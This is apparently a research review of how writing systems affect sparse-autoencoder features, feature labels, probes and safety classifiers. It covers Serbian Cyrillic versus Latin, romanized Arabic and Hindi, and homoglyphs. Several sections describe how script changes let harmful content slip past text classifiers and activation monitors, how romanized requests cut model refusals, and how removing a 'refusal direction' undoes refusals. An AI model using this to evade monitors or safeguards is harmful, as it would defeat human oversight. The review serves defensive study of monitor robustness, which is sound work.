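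The difference between scripts is also simple enough to manipulate. Gurgurov and colleagues calculated the average difference between romanized and native activations and added it at every layer as the model replied. This switched the script of the reply and mostly preserved its meaning. A difference calculated from Hindi and Arabic also switched replies in other non-Latin scripts, such as Greek and Thai, to Latin letters.

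They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Replacing the activations of only five heads, all in the later layers, switched Llama 3.1 8B from romanized Hindi to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. These experiments concern the script a model writes in, but they suggest that script is partly separate from meaning inside the model.

### Latent romanization

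Some models seem to represent a word in Latin letters internally before writing it in another script. Saji and colleagues named this latent romanization. They found it with the logit lens. A model's final step turns activations into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies that step to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives a rough picture of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

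In one example, Llama 2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, which is "darwaza" in Latin letters. Between layers 20 and 29, romanized fragments such as "aza" appeared among the predictions, and Devanagari characters replaced them later. Saji and colleagues found the same pattern in six of the seven languages they measured. The exception was Chinese, perhaps because its characters don't spell out sounds and because models' training data contains so much of it.

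Latent romanization is intermittent. At the last token of a word, romanized fragments appeared in up to about 20% of cases at a given layer in most languages. They appeared in 1% of cases or fewer at the first token. Gurgurov and colleagues found higher rates when they asked models to transliterate, for example from Malayalam script into Greek or Cyrillic.

Both studies looked at words the model was about to write, whereas a monitor that checks prompts reads the activations for words the user wrote. So they don't show that a monitor trained on Latin text will find Latin text inside the model whatever a user types. Models also don't learn to make their intermediate activations readable with the logit lens, so its results can mislead. Gurgurov and colleagues treat them as a sign of what a researcher can decode, not as proof that the model relies on romanization.

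### Which layer should a monitor read?

None of these studies tested a safety monitor, so any advice about which layers to monitor is an inference. Their results suggest that the middle layers are a better place to start than those near either end of the model.

At the beginning of the model, the activations for "voda" and "вода" reflect only their different tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) shows the effect in computer code, using an experiment that rewrote names and spacing so that the tokens changed but the program did the same thing. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the similarity between activations before and after the change was almost zero at the first layer, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the last.

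A model's later layers prepare its output in a particular script. Gurgurov and colleagues found the scripts easiest to separate in these layers, and in the larger Serbian study, feature overlap between scripts stayed high until it dropped sharply near the output. In the smallest Llama model that Verma and colleagues tested, the overlap between native and romanized neurons also peaked in the middle layers, though only at about 0.3. SAE features in that model showed no such peak.

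Google DeepMind's published probe for Gemini reads a layer near the middle. Anthropic's probe reads all the layers, so depending on its training examples, it could also put weight on later ones, where script has more influence.

A developer can't tell from overlap scores alone whether a probe will work across scripts. The layer where two scripts' features overlap most may not be the one where harmful and harmless requests are easiest to tell apart, and directions linked to refusal or harmfulness may behave differently from the average feature. The sensible test is to train the same kind of probe at several layers and measure its miss rate in each script at a fixed threshold.

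### Look-alike letters inside words

All the studies of script described so far converted whole texts. No published study seems to have measured how SAE features respond when homoglyphs replace single letters within words. The results for Serbian may not carry over, because "вода" probably appears many times in a model's training data, while "map" with a Cyrillic а rarely does, and the tokenizer is likely to break it into fragments. The closest evidence comes from studies of typos and of words that researchers deliberately split up.

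Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model on simple stories without typos. Each character was its own token, so a typo couldn't change how the tokenizer divided a word. When they put one typo into every word of some new stories, the model activated nearly 30% more SAE features at the layer they examined. Even if all the original features had stayed active, the overlap with the clean text would have been only about 0.77 (1/1.3). They counted the features but didn't check which ones stayed the same, so the true overlap may be much lower.

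Typos also hurt performance. When Suresh and colleagues put typos into 5% of the words in a set of exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a newer reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though its written reasoning usually suggested that it had noticed the typos.

The disturbance may be brief. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of probes and ordinary typos, reports that a typo sharply changes the direction of the activations at the affected token, but that the effect fades within a few tokens. A probe that reads only the altered token can therefore fail where one that reads slightly later succeeds. If someone altered every word, however, the activations might not recover between changes.

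Models can also reconstruct words that have been split into characters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed questions to three models one character at a time. At each layer, they checked whether the original tokens were among the five tokens that best matched the activations at any character. The table shows the ranges across four sets of questions, using the best layer for each.

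| Model | Original tokens recovered | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–97% | −3.5 to −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51–55% | −2.3 to −9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–71% | −30.8 to −35.8 |

The models used the recovered words. When Yang and colleagues removed the matching component from the activations, starting in the early layers, accuracy fell substantially. But recovery scores don't predict robustness across models, since Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama and lost far less accuracy.

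The models also differed in how early they recovered words, which matters for a monitor that reads a single layer. Gemma recovered most words early, while Llama recovered only about a quarter in its early layers and most of the rest much later. A probe at an early layer of Llama might therefore read little more than separate letters for many words.

The words in these tests kept their original letters. To recover "map" from "m", Cyrillic "а" and "p", a model would also have to treat the Cyrillic letter as a Latin "a". Yang and colleagues didn't test whether models do that.

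## Do feature labels say in which scripts a feature works?

Feature labels rarely indicate which scripts a feature works in. A label such as "rivers and drinking water" names a topic, and a reader will naturally assume that the feature responds to that topic in any script. In tests on Google's Gemma 3, features with labels of this kind often failed to respond to the same content in Serbian, and in the later layers they failed more often when the Serbian was written in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. The labels didn't indicate either problem. This matters most for monitors that people build by choosing features by their labels, since a trained SAE probe doesn't use labels.

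### How a language model labels a feature

Automatic labelling dates from 2023, when GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the project. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAE features. It has three steps:

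1. Run a large sample of text through the model and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. Pick passages that activated the feature, mark the tokens it responded to, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. They showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens each. The answer becomes the label.
3. Give the label to a language model along with other passages, and ask which of them activate the feature. The more it gets right, the higher the label's score.

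The second step would cost about $200 for a million features. Many researchers look up the results on Neuronpedia, a public website that offers several labelling methods. One of these methods gives the labelling model only 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations, plus the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

Suppose the text sample contains a thousand English passages about water and three in Serbian Cyrillic. Two features respond strongly to the English passages, but only one of them also responds, weakly, to the Cyrillic ones. The 40 strongest passages for each feature are all in English, so both may well get the label "rivers and drinking water". The scoring step won't reveal the difference either, unless it includes Cyrillic passages.

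### Labels fit the strongest examples best

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from only the examples that activate a feature most strongly with labels written from the whole range of activations. Labels from the strongest examples were more specific and better for ruling out passages that don't activate the feature. But they were less accurate on passages that activate it weakly, and text in a rare script might well activate it weakly. Labels from the whole range covered more cases, though some were too vague to be useful.

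A label can fit a feature's few strongest passages but not the next few. In a small test in the LessWrong post *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 features of Gemma 3 27B from the five passages that activated each one most strongly. When another model used the labels to recognise the next ten passages, it did little better than chance. One label referred to Redbubble, an online marketplace. The feature's top three passages were about Redbubble, but the seventh was a note about a software fix and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. The scoring method may partly explain the poor results.

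Evaluations often miss what the labels miss. *Beyond Top Activations* criticises studies with human raters because the raters usually see only the inputs that activate a feature most. *FADE* (2025) scores labels on four measures, on the grounds that any single one can be misleading.

The people who make labels already know about these problems. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the GPT-2 explanations and found that even the best-scoring 0.6% were far from faithful. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* acknowledges that automatic labelling often fails.

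### Wrong labels and unreliable features

If a feature labelled "water" stays inactive on a passage about water, the label may be too broad, and perhaps the feature responds only to bottled water. The label may also fairly describe a feature that sometimes fails to activate.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, tested labels by having a language model write text to fit them and checking whether the text activated the feature. The success rate was 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels, depending on the model and layer, and higher for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 19% to 56%. One default label described web development and programming in general, but the feature seems to respond to a single language, Dart. A passage about HTML, which fits the label, didn't activate it.

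Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left labels out of the test so that a bad label couldn't cause a failure. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated it. Most features in a Gemma 2 model did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that had activated the feature, so most of the failures were probably due to the feature rather than the passage.

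Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for which the passages that activate it most strongly are all harmful requests. Those passages can't show whether it responds to every harmful request or only to certain ones. One known reason a feature misses some cases is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a "maths" feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because an "algebra" feature does instead.

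Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another cause in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input. A feature can drop out because other features now score higher, even if its own score barely changes. When they paraphrased text for GPT-2, features just above the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Surprisingly, raising k from 32 to 128 made rare features less reliable, reducing the share of paraphrases on which they stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%. A change of script might push features below the cut-off in the same way, but Huang and colleagues tested only rewording.

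### The same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian

Karne's June 2026 study tested features and their labels across scripts. It used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about a third each from news, children's textbooks and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of every English sentence and translated it into the other languages. Two native speakers of each language checked the paraphrases for meaning and naturalness. They accepted 96% of the English, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian paraphrases unchanged and edited the rest, usually changing one to three words.

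Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at each sentence's last token, in every layer. The table shows the average Jaccard overlaps.

| What changes | Sentences compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
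| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The 0.39 is the most informative figure because an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase have almost nothing in common except their meaning, yet their feature overlap is three times that of unrelated sentences. The overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many features must therefore respond to meaning, which fits Karne's smaller Serbian study from March. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern with lower scores, including 0.48 for a change of script.

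### How often labelled features miss

A person who reads a label relies on a single feature, but an overlap describes a whole set of them, so for the second experiment Karne picked individual features that seemed to track meaning and had labels describing a topic.

Karne paired each English sentence with the features that were active on both the sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Karne then looked up each feature's Neuronpedia label, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used another model to discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This left between 1,072 and 2,236 feature-sentence pairs at each of the four layers that had Neuronpedia labels.

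Each pair then faced the same content in other forms. The miss rate is the share of pairs in which the feature was inactive.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

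At layer 53, a feature missed about one English paraphrase in 14 but more than one Serbian Cyrillic sentence in three. Features became more reliable with depth in English but less reliable in Serbian. The gap between the two Serbian scripts also grew with depth. It was indistinguishable from chance at layer 16, but at layer 53 the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 1.23 to 1.48.

The comparison between languages is less reliable than the one between scripts, because every feature was selected for responding to the sentence in English and Russian, which biases the results toward those two languages. Karne therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper bound. Neither Serbian version was used in the selection, so this bias doesn't affect the ratio between them.

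The features did respond selectively. At layer 53, they were active on only about 4% to 6% of unrelated sentences, depending on the language and script. At layer 16 the figure was over 20%, which means many of the features there must be quite broad.

### Why meaning can't explain the script gap

The two Serbian versions differ only in script, so a feature that responded only to meaning would be active on both or on neither.

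The gap also appeared with other sentences and labels. It was about as large for the Serbian paraphrases, with 24.8% for Latin and 33.6% for Cyrillic at layer 53, and it appeared in every topic group Karne examined. Labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave a ratio of 1.36 at layer 53, almost the same as Claude's. The ratio reached 1.33 in the deepest tested layer of Gemma 3 12B and 1.18 in the 1B model, though the 1B figure has a wide margin of error.

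Karne also repeated the analysis without discarding any labels and got similar ratios. The gap therefore comes from the features themselves, so better labels could make people aware of it but wouldn't close it.

The Cyrillic sentences averaged 45 tokens and the Latin ones 39.5, but the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the two versions' features overlapped. Karne didn't run the same check on the miss rates.

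### A possible link to training data

Karne's preferred explanation is that features work best on the forms of text that a model saw most often in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web. Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, probably most of it in Latin letters. The average miss rates across the four layers follow the same order:

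- English paraphrases: 10.1%
- Russian originals: 15.3%
- Serbian Latin: 22.2%
- Serbian Cyrillic: 26.1%

Four points in the expected order are only weak evidence, and the selection method would have put English and Russian ahead of Serbian anyway. The contrast between the two Serbian scripts is better evidence. If the explanation is right, plenty of Russian in the training data doesn't fully make up for a shortage of Serbian Cyrillic, even though the two alphabets share most of their letters. A direct test would need models trained on known amounts of each script.

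### What counts as a miss

Some of the misses are less serious because the missed sentence does not contain the labelled concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" responded to the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners but missed the Serbian Cyrillic version. A monitor for emergency preparedness would not need to flag that sentence in any script.

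The 34.6% is therefore not the rate at which labelled concepts go undetected in Serbian Cyrillic. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how often the concept was present when the feature did respond, and Karne's check covered only misses.

Other misses are clear failures. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Conversely, a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" responded to a sentence about infectious diseases in Serbian Cyrillic but not in Serbian Latin.

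Karne's results also depend on reading only the last token. The "Olympic athletes" feature might have been active at the Cyrillic word for "skier" and inactive by the end of the sentence. A monitor that checks every token could catch this, so its miss rates might be lower. But Karne counted any activation above zero as a response, and a monitor with a higher threshold would miss more.

### A monitor that watches three features

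Suppose a monitor for messages about water uses three features at layer 53, labelled "rivers and drinking water", "rain and floods" and "plumbing", and raises an alarm if any of them is active. Suppose also that each feature misses 34.6% of Serbian Cyrillic messages that concern all three topics.

If the misses are independent, the chance that all three features miss the same message is 0.346³, or about 4%. If the features always miss the same messages, the chance is 34.6%, and the second and third features add nothing. To avoid false alarms, a stricter monitor might raise an alarm only when all three features are active, but it would then miss any message that even one feature misses.

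| Text | One feature misses | All three miss, if independent | At least one misses, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% | 0.04% | 20% |
| Serbian Latin | 25.6% | 1.7% | 59% |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 34.6% | 4.1% | 72% |

If the three features always miss the same texts, the first column of percentages applies to both kinds of monitor. If they miss texts independently, the any-of-three monitor fails much less often in every script, but the relative gap between scripts widens. A single feature misses Serbian Cyrillic about five times as often as English, and the any-of-three monitor would then miss it about a hundred times as often as English.

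Karne doesn't report how often features miss the same sentence, so the study doesn't show whether their misses tend to coincide. They would tend to if the model represented certain Cyrillic sentences poorly as a whole, but would coincide less if each feature had its own weaknesses. Karne also notes that when a specific feature misses, a more general one may be active in its place. A monitor watching the general feature would then still catch the message.

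### Harmful content

Karne's sentences are about travel, science, politics and similar subjects, and the study didn't test any feature that a safety team would use to detect harm. The closest evidence comes from *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026), which selected features from data without using feature labels. For each of eight languages, the study found the five features at every layer that best predicted a harmful reply from the model, and the five that best predicted a harmless one.

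In the last third of the layers, English shared few of these features with any other language. The overlap was at most 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.042 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.125 in Qwen2.5 7B. Two sets of five with one feature in common score 1/9, or 0.11, so English typically shared about one feature or none. Someone who picked harm-related features from English data alone would therefore have missed most of the top features for other languages.

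Script can't be the only reason, because German, Vietnamese and Indonesian also use Latin letters. In Qwen, features tied to harmful replies had an overlap of 0.515 between Arabic and Russian, despite their different scripts. Comparing only the top five features also exaggerates the differences, since a feature that ranks fifth in one language and sixth in another counts as unshared. These features predict how the model will reply, which isn't the same as detecting a harmful request.

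### Proposed remedies

Karne suggests drawing the examples for each label from several languages, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes labels more accurate across scripts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) comes closest. In that project, GPT-4.1 labelled 540 features using text in 15 languages, for about $50 including scoring. But all 540 features were tied to particular languages, so the project doesn't show whether the method helps with features for topics. Adding languages to the sample may not be enough, because the strongest examples could still all be in English. The labelling model might need to see some examples from each language, however weak.

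Better labelling models help in general. He and colleagues trained one to prefer labels that lead to text that activates the feature, and its labels beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's on that measure in all six comparisons. They didn't break the results down by language or script.

Karne also suggests flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent sentences, but this too is untested for scripts. Huang and colleagues tried to repair such features instead. They trained SAEs to keep a feature ranked above its competitors when the wording changes, and rare features then stayed active on 8.83 percentage points more of the paraphrases. The same kind of training could in principle use pairs of Serbian Latin and Cyrillic sentences, but Huang and colleagues didn't try it on different scripts.

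## Do safety monitors miss harmful content in another script?

Safety classifiers that read text miss some harmful content when its script changes, although the published figures often don't separate the effect of script from the effects of language and translation. The evidence on monitors that read activations is indirect. It comes from studies of whether models refuse harmful requests in other languages and scripts, and of what happens to the internal signals behind refusal. No published test appears to compare a deployed activation monitor's miss rates for the same content in two scripts.

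### Classifiers that read the text

A common way to screen messages is to ask a language model to label them. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) tested how consistently five models do this for Urdu. About 246 million people speak Urdu, and they usually write it in a form of the Arabic script but often use Latin letters on social media.

Each model labelled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated each post into English and labelled the translation. Kara-Isitt and colleagues calculated the share of posts whose label changed and the share "missed in Urdu", meaning that the model labelled the original normal but flagged the translation.

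| Model | Label changed | Missed in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |
| Median | 18.0% | 4.3% |

The two small open models did worst on both measures. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

GPT-4o changed its label for 18.0% of posts but missed only 2.4% in Urdu. In the other cases, it either flagged only the original or switched between "hateful" and "offensive".

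The 4.3% is a share of all posts, including harmless ones, so it isn't a miss rate in the usual sense either. If half the posts were harmful, a model with that figure would have missed 8.6% of the harmful ones. The measure also leaves out harmful posts that a model passes in both languages. All five models called 1,216 posts normal in their original form, though human annotators had labelled them hateful. Kara-Isitt and colleagues haven't yet checked whether the models or the annotators were wrong.

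Translation quality is a serious confound. To measure its effect, Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated the test on three models, using 125 posts translated by two outside systems. With Google Translate, labels changed for 12.0% to 15.2% of the posts, depending on the model. With NLLB-200, an open translation model, they changed for 19.2% to 24.8%.

A given model also labelled the two English versions of a post differently in about 14% to 23% of cases, roughly as often as it did the Urdu original and an English translation. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from small differences in wording rather than from script.

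The study can't separate script from language, because translating into English changes the language and often the script. Two of the five Urdu datasets were already in Latin letters, one of them mixed with English, and every model changed its labels least often on these two. Kara-Isitt and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in content. In *BanglaShield* (2026), however, which compared scripts within one language, six language models passed 63.4% of unsafe romanized prompts as safe, compared with 47.0% of those in Bangla script.

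Some developers use guardrail models, which are built to flag unsafe prompts and replies. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 of them on text altered with typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled wording. Simple changes got past most of the models. Disguised keywords are closer to homoglyph substitution than to a change of alphabet, so the result suggests that guardrail models have trouble with odd spellings, but not necessarily with ordinary Serbian in Cyrillic.

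### A refusal direction shared across languages

A monitor that reads activations could avoid some of these problems if the model represented harmful requests in the same way whatever their script. Research on refusal offers some support for this idea. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a model does so. To find this refusal direction, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

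r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

They can then test what the direction does by removing it. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, then removing it from an activation x gives

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

For example, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the model stops refusing after this change, the direction must have been involved in refusal.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. The full set covers seven writing systems. Removing the refusal direction calculated from English greatly reduced refusals in the other languages too, and directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Adding a direction made models refuse nearly every harmful prompt in most languages.

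The part of the model that triggers refusal therefore seems largely independent of script. Yoruba was a partial exception, although it uses Latin letters. Models often complied with harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, and adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance only from 58% to 28%, whereas compliance fell to zero for most other languages.

A shared direction isn't enough for a monitor, which also needs harmful and harmless prompts to have clearly different activations. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, it compares a, the average distance to prompts of the same kind, with b, the average distance to prompts of the other kind:

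silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

If a is 2 and b is 4, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

All three models separated the prompts best in English. But German, which uses Latin letters, scored about the same as Chinese and Thai, so most of the loss seems to come from leaving English rather than the Latin script. The study can't isolate the effect of script because it compares translations, not the same language written in two scripts.

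Wang and colleagues also took their readings after the end of the user's message, where activations tend to reflect whether the model will refuse. Weak separation there may mean that the model is less likely to refuse, even if it recognised the harm earlier.

### Where the shared signal weakens

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less in common between English and four African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language, the study calculated the difference between harmful and harmless activations, as Wang and colleagues had done. It then measured how much of the English difference this contained:

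retained share = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

If the English difference is (4, 0) and the other is (1, 2), the retained share is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. A negative share means that the other difference points partly in the opposite direction.

The main results cover 12 pairs of model and language, from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 11 pairs, the translated questions retained less than 10% of the English difference, and in six of those the share was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results.

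Script explains little of this, since Hausa, Swahili and Twi all use Latin letters and Hausa retained almost nothing in any of the three models. A more likely cause is that models of this size handle these languages poorly and have had little or no safety training in them. The models sometimes copied the prompt, switched to another language or produced garbled Amharic. Oppong and colleagues warn that tokenizers split Amharic into so many fragments that this may distort the measurements independently of safety.

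They also trained a probe on English prompts and applied it to the other languages, which is closer to how a monitor works. The probe's confidence that a harmful prompt was unsafe varied greatly between layers and was often low for Hausa and Twi. For Swahili in Mistral it was fairly high, even though the retained share was negative, so a low share doesn't prove that a trained probe will miss the content. The probe's confidence on harmful prompts doesn't establish its miss rate, because the miss rate also depends on the threshold for flagging a prompt.

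*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports more hopeful results. In the models it studied, harmful and harmless prompts in less widely used languages could still be separated along a direction taken from widely used ones, but their scores could weaken or shift. A monitor with a threshold set on English could then miss many harmful prompts. The study argues that a small amount of data in the target language can repair refusals when the signal is weak; a missing signal would be harder to fix.

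Single SAE features may be less stable than a direction that combines many activations. In one small experiment with Gemma 2 2B, a feature that correlated with refusal in English correlated with non-refusal in Japanese. The experimenter chose it from about 16,000 features because it predicted refusal in English, so the result may be partly due to chance. Nobody checked the machine translations into Japanese, and the replies stopped after 30 tokens, perhaps before some polite refusals became explicit.

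All these results involve a change of language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) argue in *Minionese* that romanizing text from other scripts weakens a model's internal signal of harm. But whenever they say what input produced a probe result, it was an ordinary translation.

### Requests that models can read but don't refuse

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, changed how the text was written while keeping the language the same. The study used 200 harmful requests from a public test set, in Arabic, Hindi and English. Each request also had a rewritten form in each language, with the Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters and some of the English letters replaced. Ten openly available models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, replied to all six versions of each request, producing 12,000 replies.

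Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the replies into four groups. The table averages the results over all ten models and the three languages.

| Reply | Ordinary form | Rewritten form |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 94.6% | 35.0% |
| Answers on topic | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Writes about something else | 0.9% | 57.8% |
| Produces unusable text | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Refusals fell by about 60 percentage points, but on-topic answers hardly increased. The models mostly wrote about something else, as if they had misread the request. Gemini's classification of the replies seems fairly reliable. On the basic question of whether a reply addressed the request at all, human annotators agreed with Gemini on 87.5% to 95.5% of a sample, depending on the language.

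Perhaps the models couldn't read the rewritten text. Bin Safi checked this with two tests in which the model never responds to the request itself, so its willingness to refuse shouldn't affect the result.

In the first test, the model converts the request back to its ordinary script, and a program scores the output's character similarity to the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match. Five of six models scored at least 0.5 on more than 97% of the romanized Hindi requests, and their average scores were between 0.77 and 0.93. But a model could convert the text letter by letter without understanding the words.

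The second test is a multiple-choice question. Bin Safi gives the model the rewritten request and four similar possible meanings, then records the model's probability for each answer letter. Small models often favour one letter regardless of the question, so every item appears four times with the correct answer in a different position. As a control, the model must also recognise an exact copy of a text. Bin Safi excluded the six of 18 combinations of model and rewritten form that failed this control.

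In the remaining 12, the models identified the meaning of the request more often than they answered or refused it, by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points. Qwen3 4B identified the meaning of 78.5% of the romanized Arabic requests but refused only about 5% of them, compared with 94% of the same requests in Arabic script.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because guessing scores 25% on a question with four options. The effect is clearest in a harder version of the test, where the four meanings were in English and the models couldn't match letters by sound. Scores ranged from 47.0% to 75.5%, 15.0 to 53.5 points above the share of requests the models engaged with. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gap, scoring 47% on romanized Hindi and engaging with 32% of the requests. If it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 29% of the answers ((47 − 25) ÷ 75), and the gap disappears. For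 the three Qwen models, the same correction still leaves a gap of more than 30 points.

The models refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they had identified, and 8% of the rest. So the Qwen models, at least, could often recover a meaning when asked to, but didn't use it in an ordinary reply. Activation monitors read a message while the model processes it normally, so a good score on a multiple-choice question doesn't show that the meaning is present in the activations they read.

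### What changes inside the models

Bin Safi also used SAEs and similar feature dictionaries to compare the 100 most active features for each request in its ordinary form and when rewritten in another script. The overlap was between 0.21 and 0.54, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for paraphrases in the same script, so changing the script altered the most active features more than paraphrasing did.

Karne found the opposite for Serbian, where changing the script altered the active features less than paraphrasing did. A plausible reason is that both Serbian scripts are standard and fairly common in training data, whereas people romanize Arabic in many inconsistent ways. The overlap fell as much for harmless requests as for harmful ones. Rewriting therefore seems to affect how a model processes text in general, with no special effect on harmful content.

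The refusal direction carried over unevenly. Bin Safi first confirmed that it works across languages written in their ordinary scripts. In the two larger models tested, removing a direction taken from one language undid 33% to 92% of refusals in another. In three Gemma models that refused enough romanized Arabic requests to measure, removing the Arabic direction undid 45% to 100% of those refusals.

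The results differed for rewritten English, which Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B read well. Removing the English direction undid 29% of Gemma's refusals and none of Llama's. These models must have another way of refusing rewritten text. A monitor built only on the English direction might miss requests that the model recognises and refuses.

### Why lost refusals overstate harm

Many jailbreak studies count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. By that standard, rewriting the requests succeeded 65% of the time in Bin Safi's tests. But most of the replies were off topic and would have been no use to an attacker. Even an on-topic reply, such as a general warning about explosives, can be harmless.

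A second model, from a different developer, therefore checked the 548 on-topic replies for specific and usable harmful content. It found such content in 116 of them, or 1.0% of all 12,000 replies. The share was at most 4.5% for any one model and rewritten form.

In the breakdown by model, 50 of the 116 harmful replies came from rewritten requests and 66 from requests in their ordinary form. Rewriting thus removed most refusals in these models without making harmful answers more common overall.

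The replies in this test stopped after 96 tokens, so some may have ended before they became harmful. Bin Safi also examined 750 replies to rewritten requests, each up to 256 tokens long. Eleven, or 1.5%, contained specific harmful content, and no combination of model and form exceeded 4.0%. Even 256 tokens is short for detailed instructions, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

Changing the script doesn't always make models refuse less. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that when models had to reply in a fixed format, romanized and mixed-script prompts in South Asian languages got past refusal less often than native-script ones. However, it measured this with harmless tasks surrounded by jailbreak instructions.

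### Asking the model to decode the request first

If models can recover a request's meaning but don't use it, making them write it out might help. Bin Safi asked each model to convert the request into its ordinary form, then gave the converted text back to the same model as a new request. The test used 50 requests for each combination of the five models and three rewritten forms.

Refusals rose in 11 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest increase was for Gemma 3 4B on romanized Hindi, from 34% to 86%. The model refused all of the same requests in Hindi script, so decoding closed 79% of the gap between the two.

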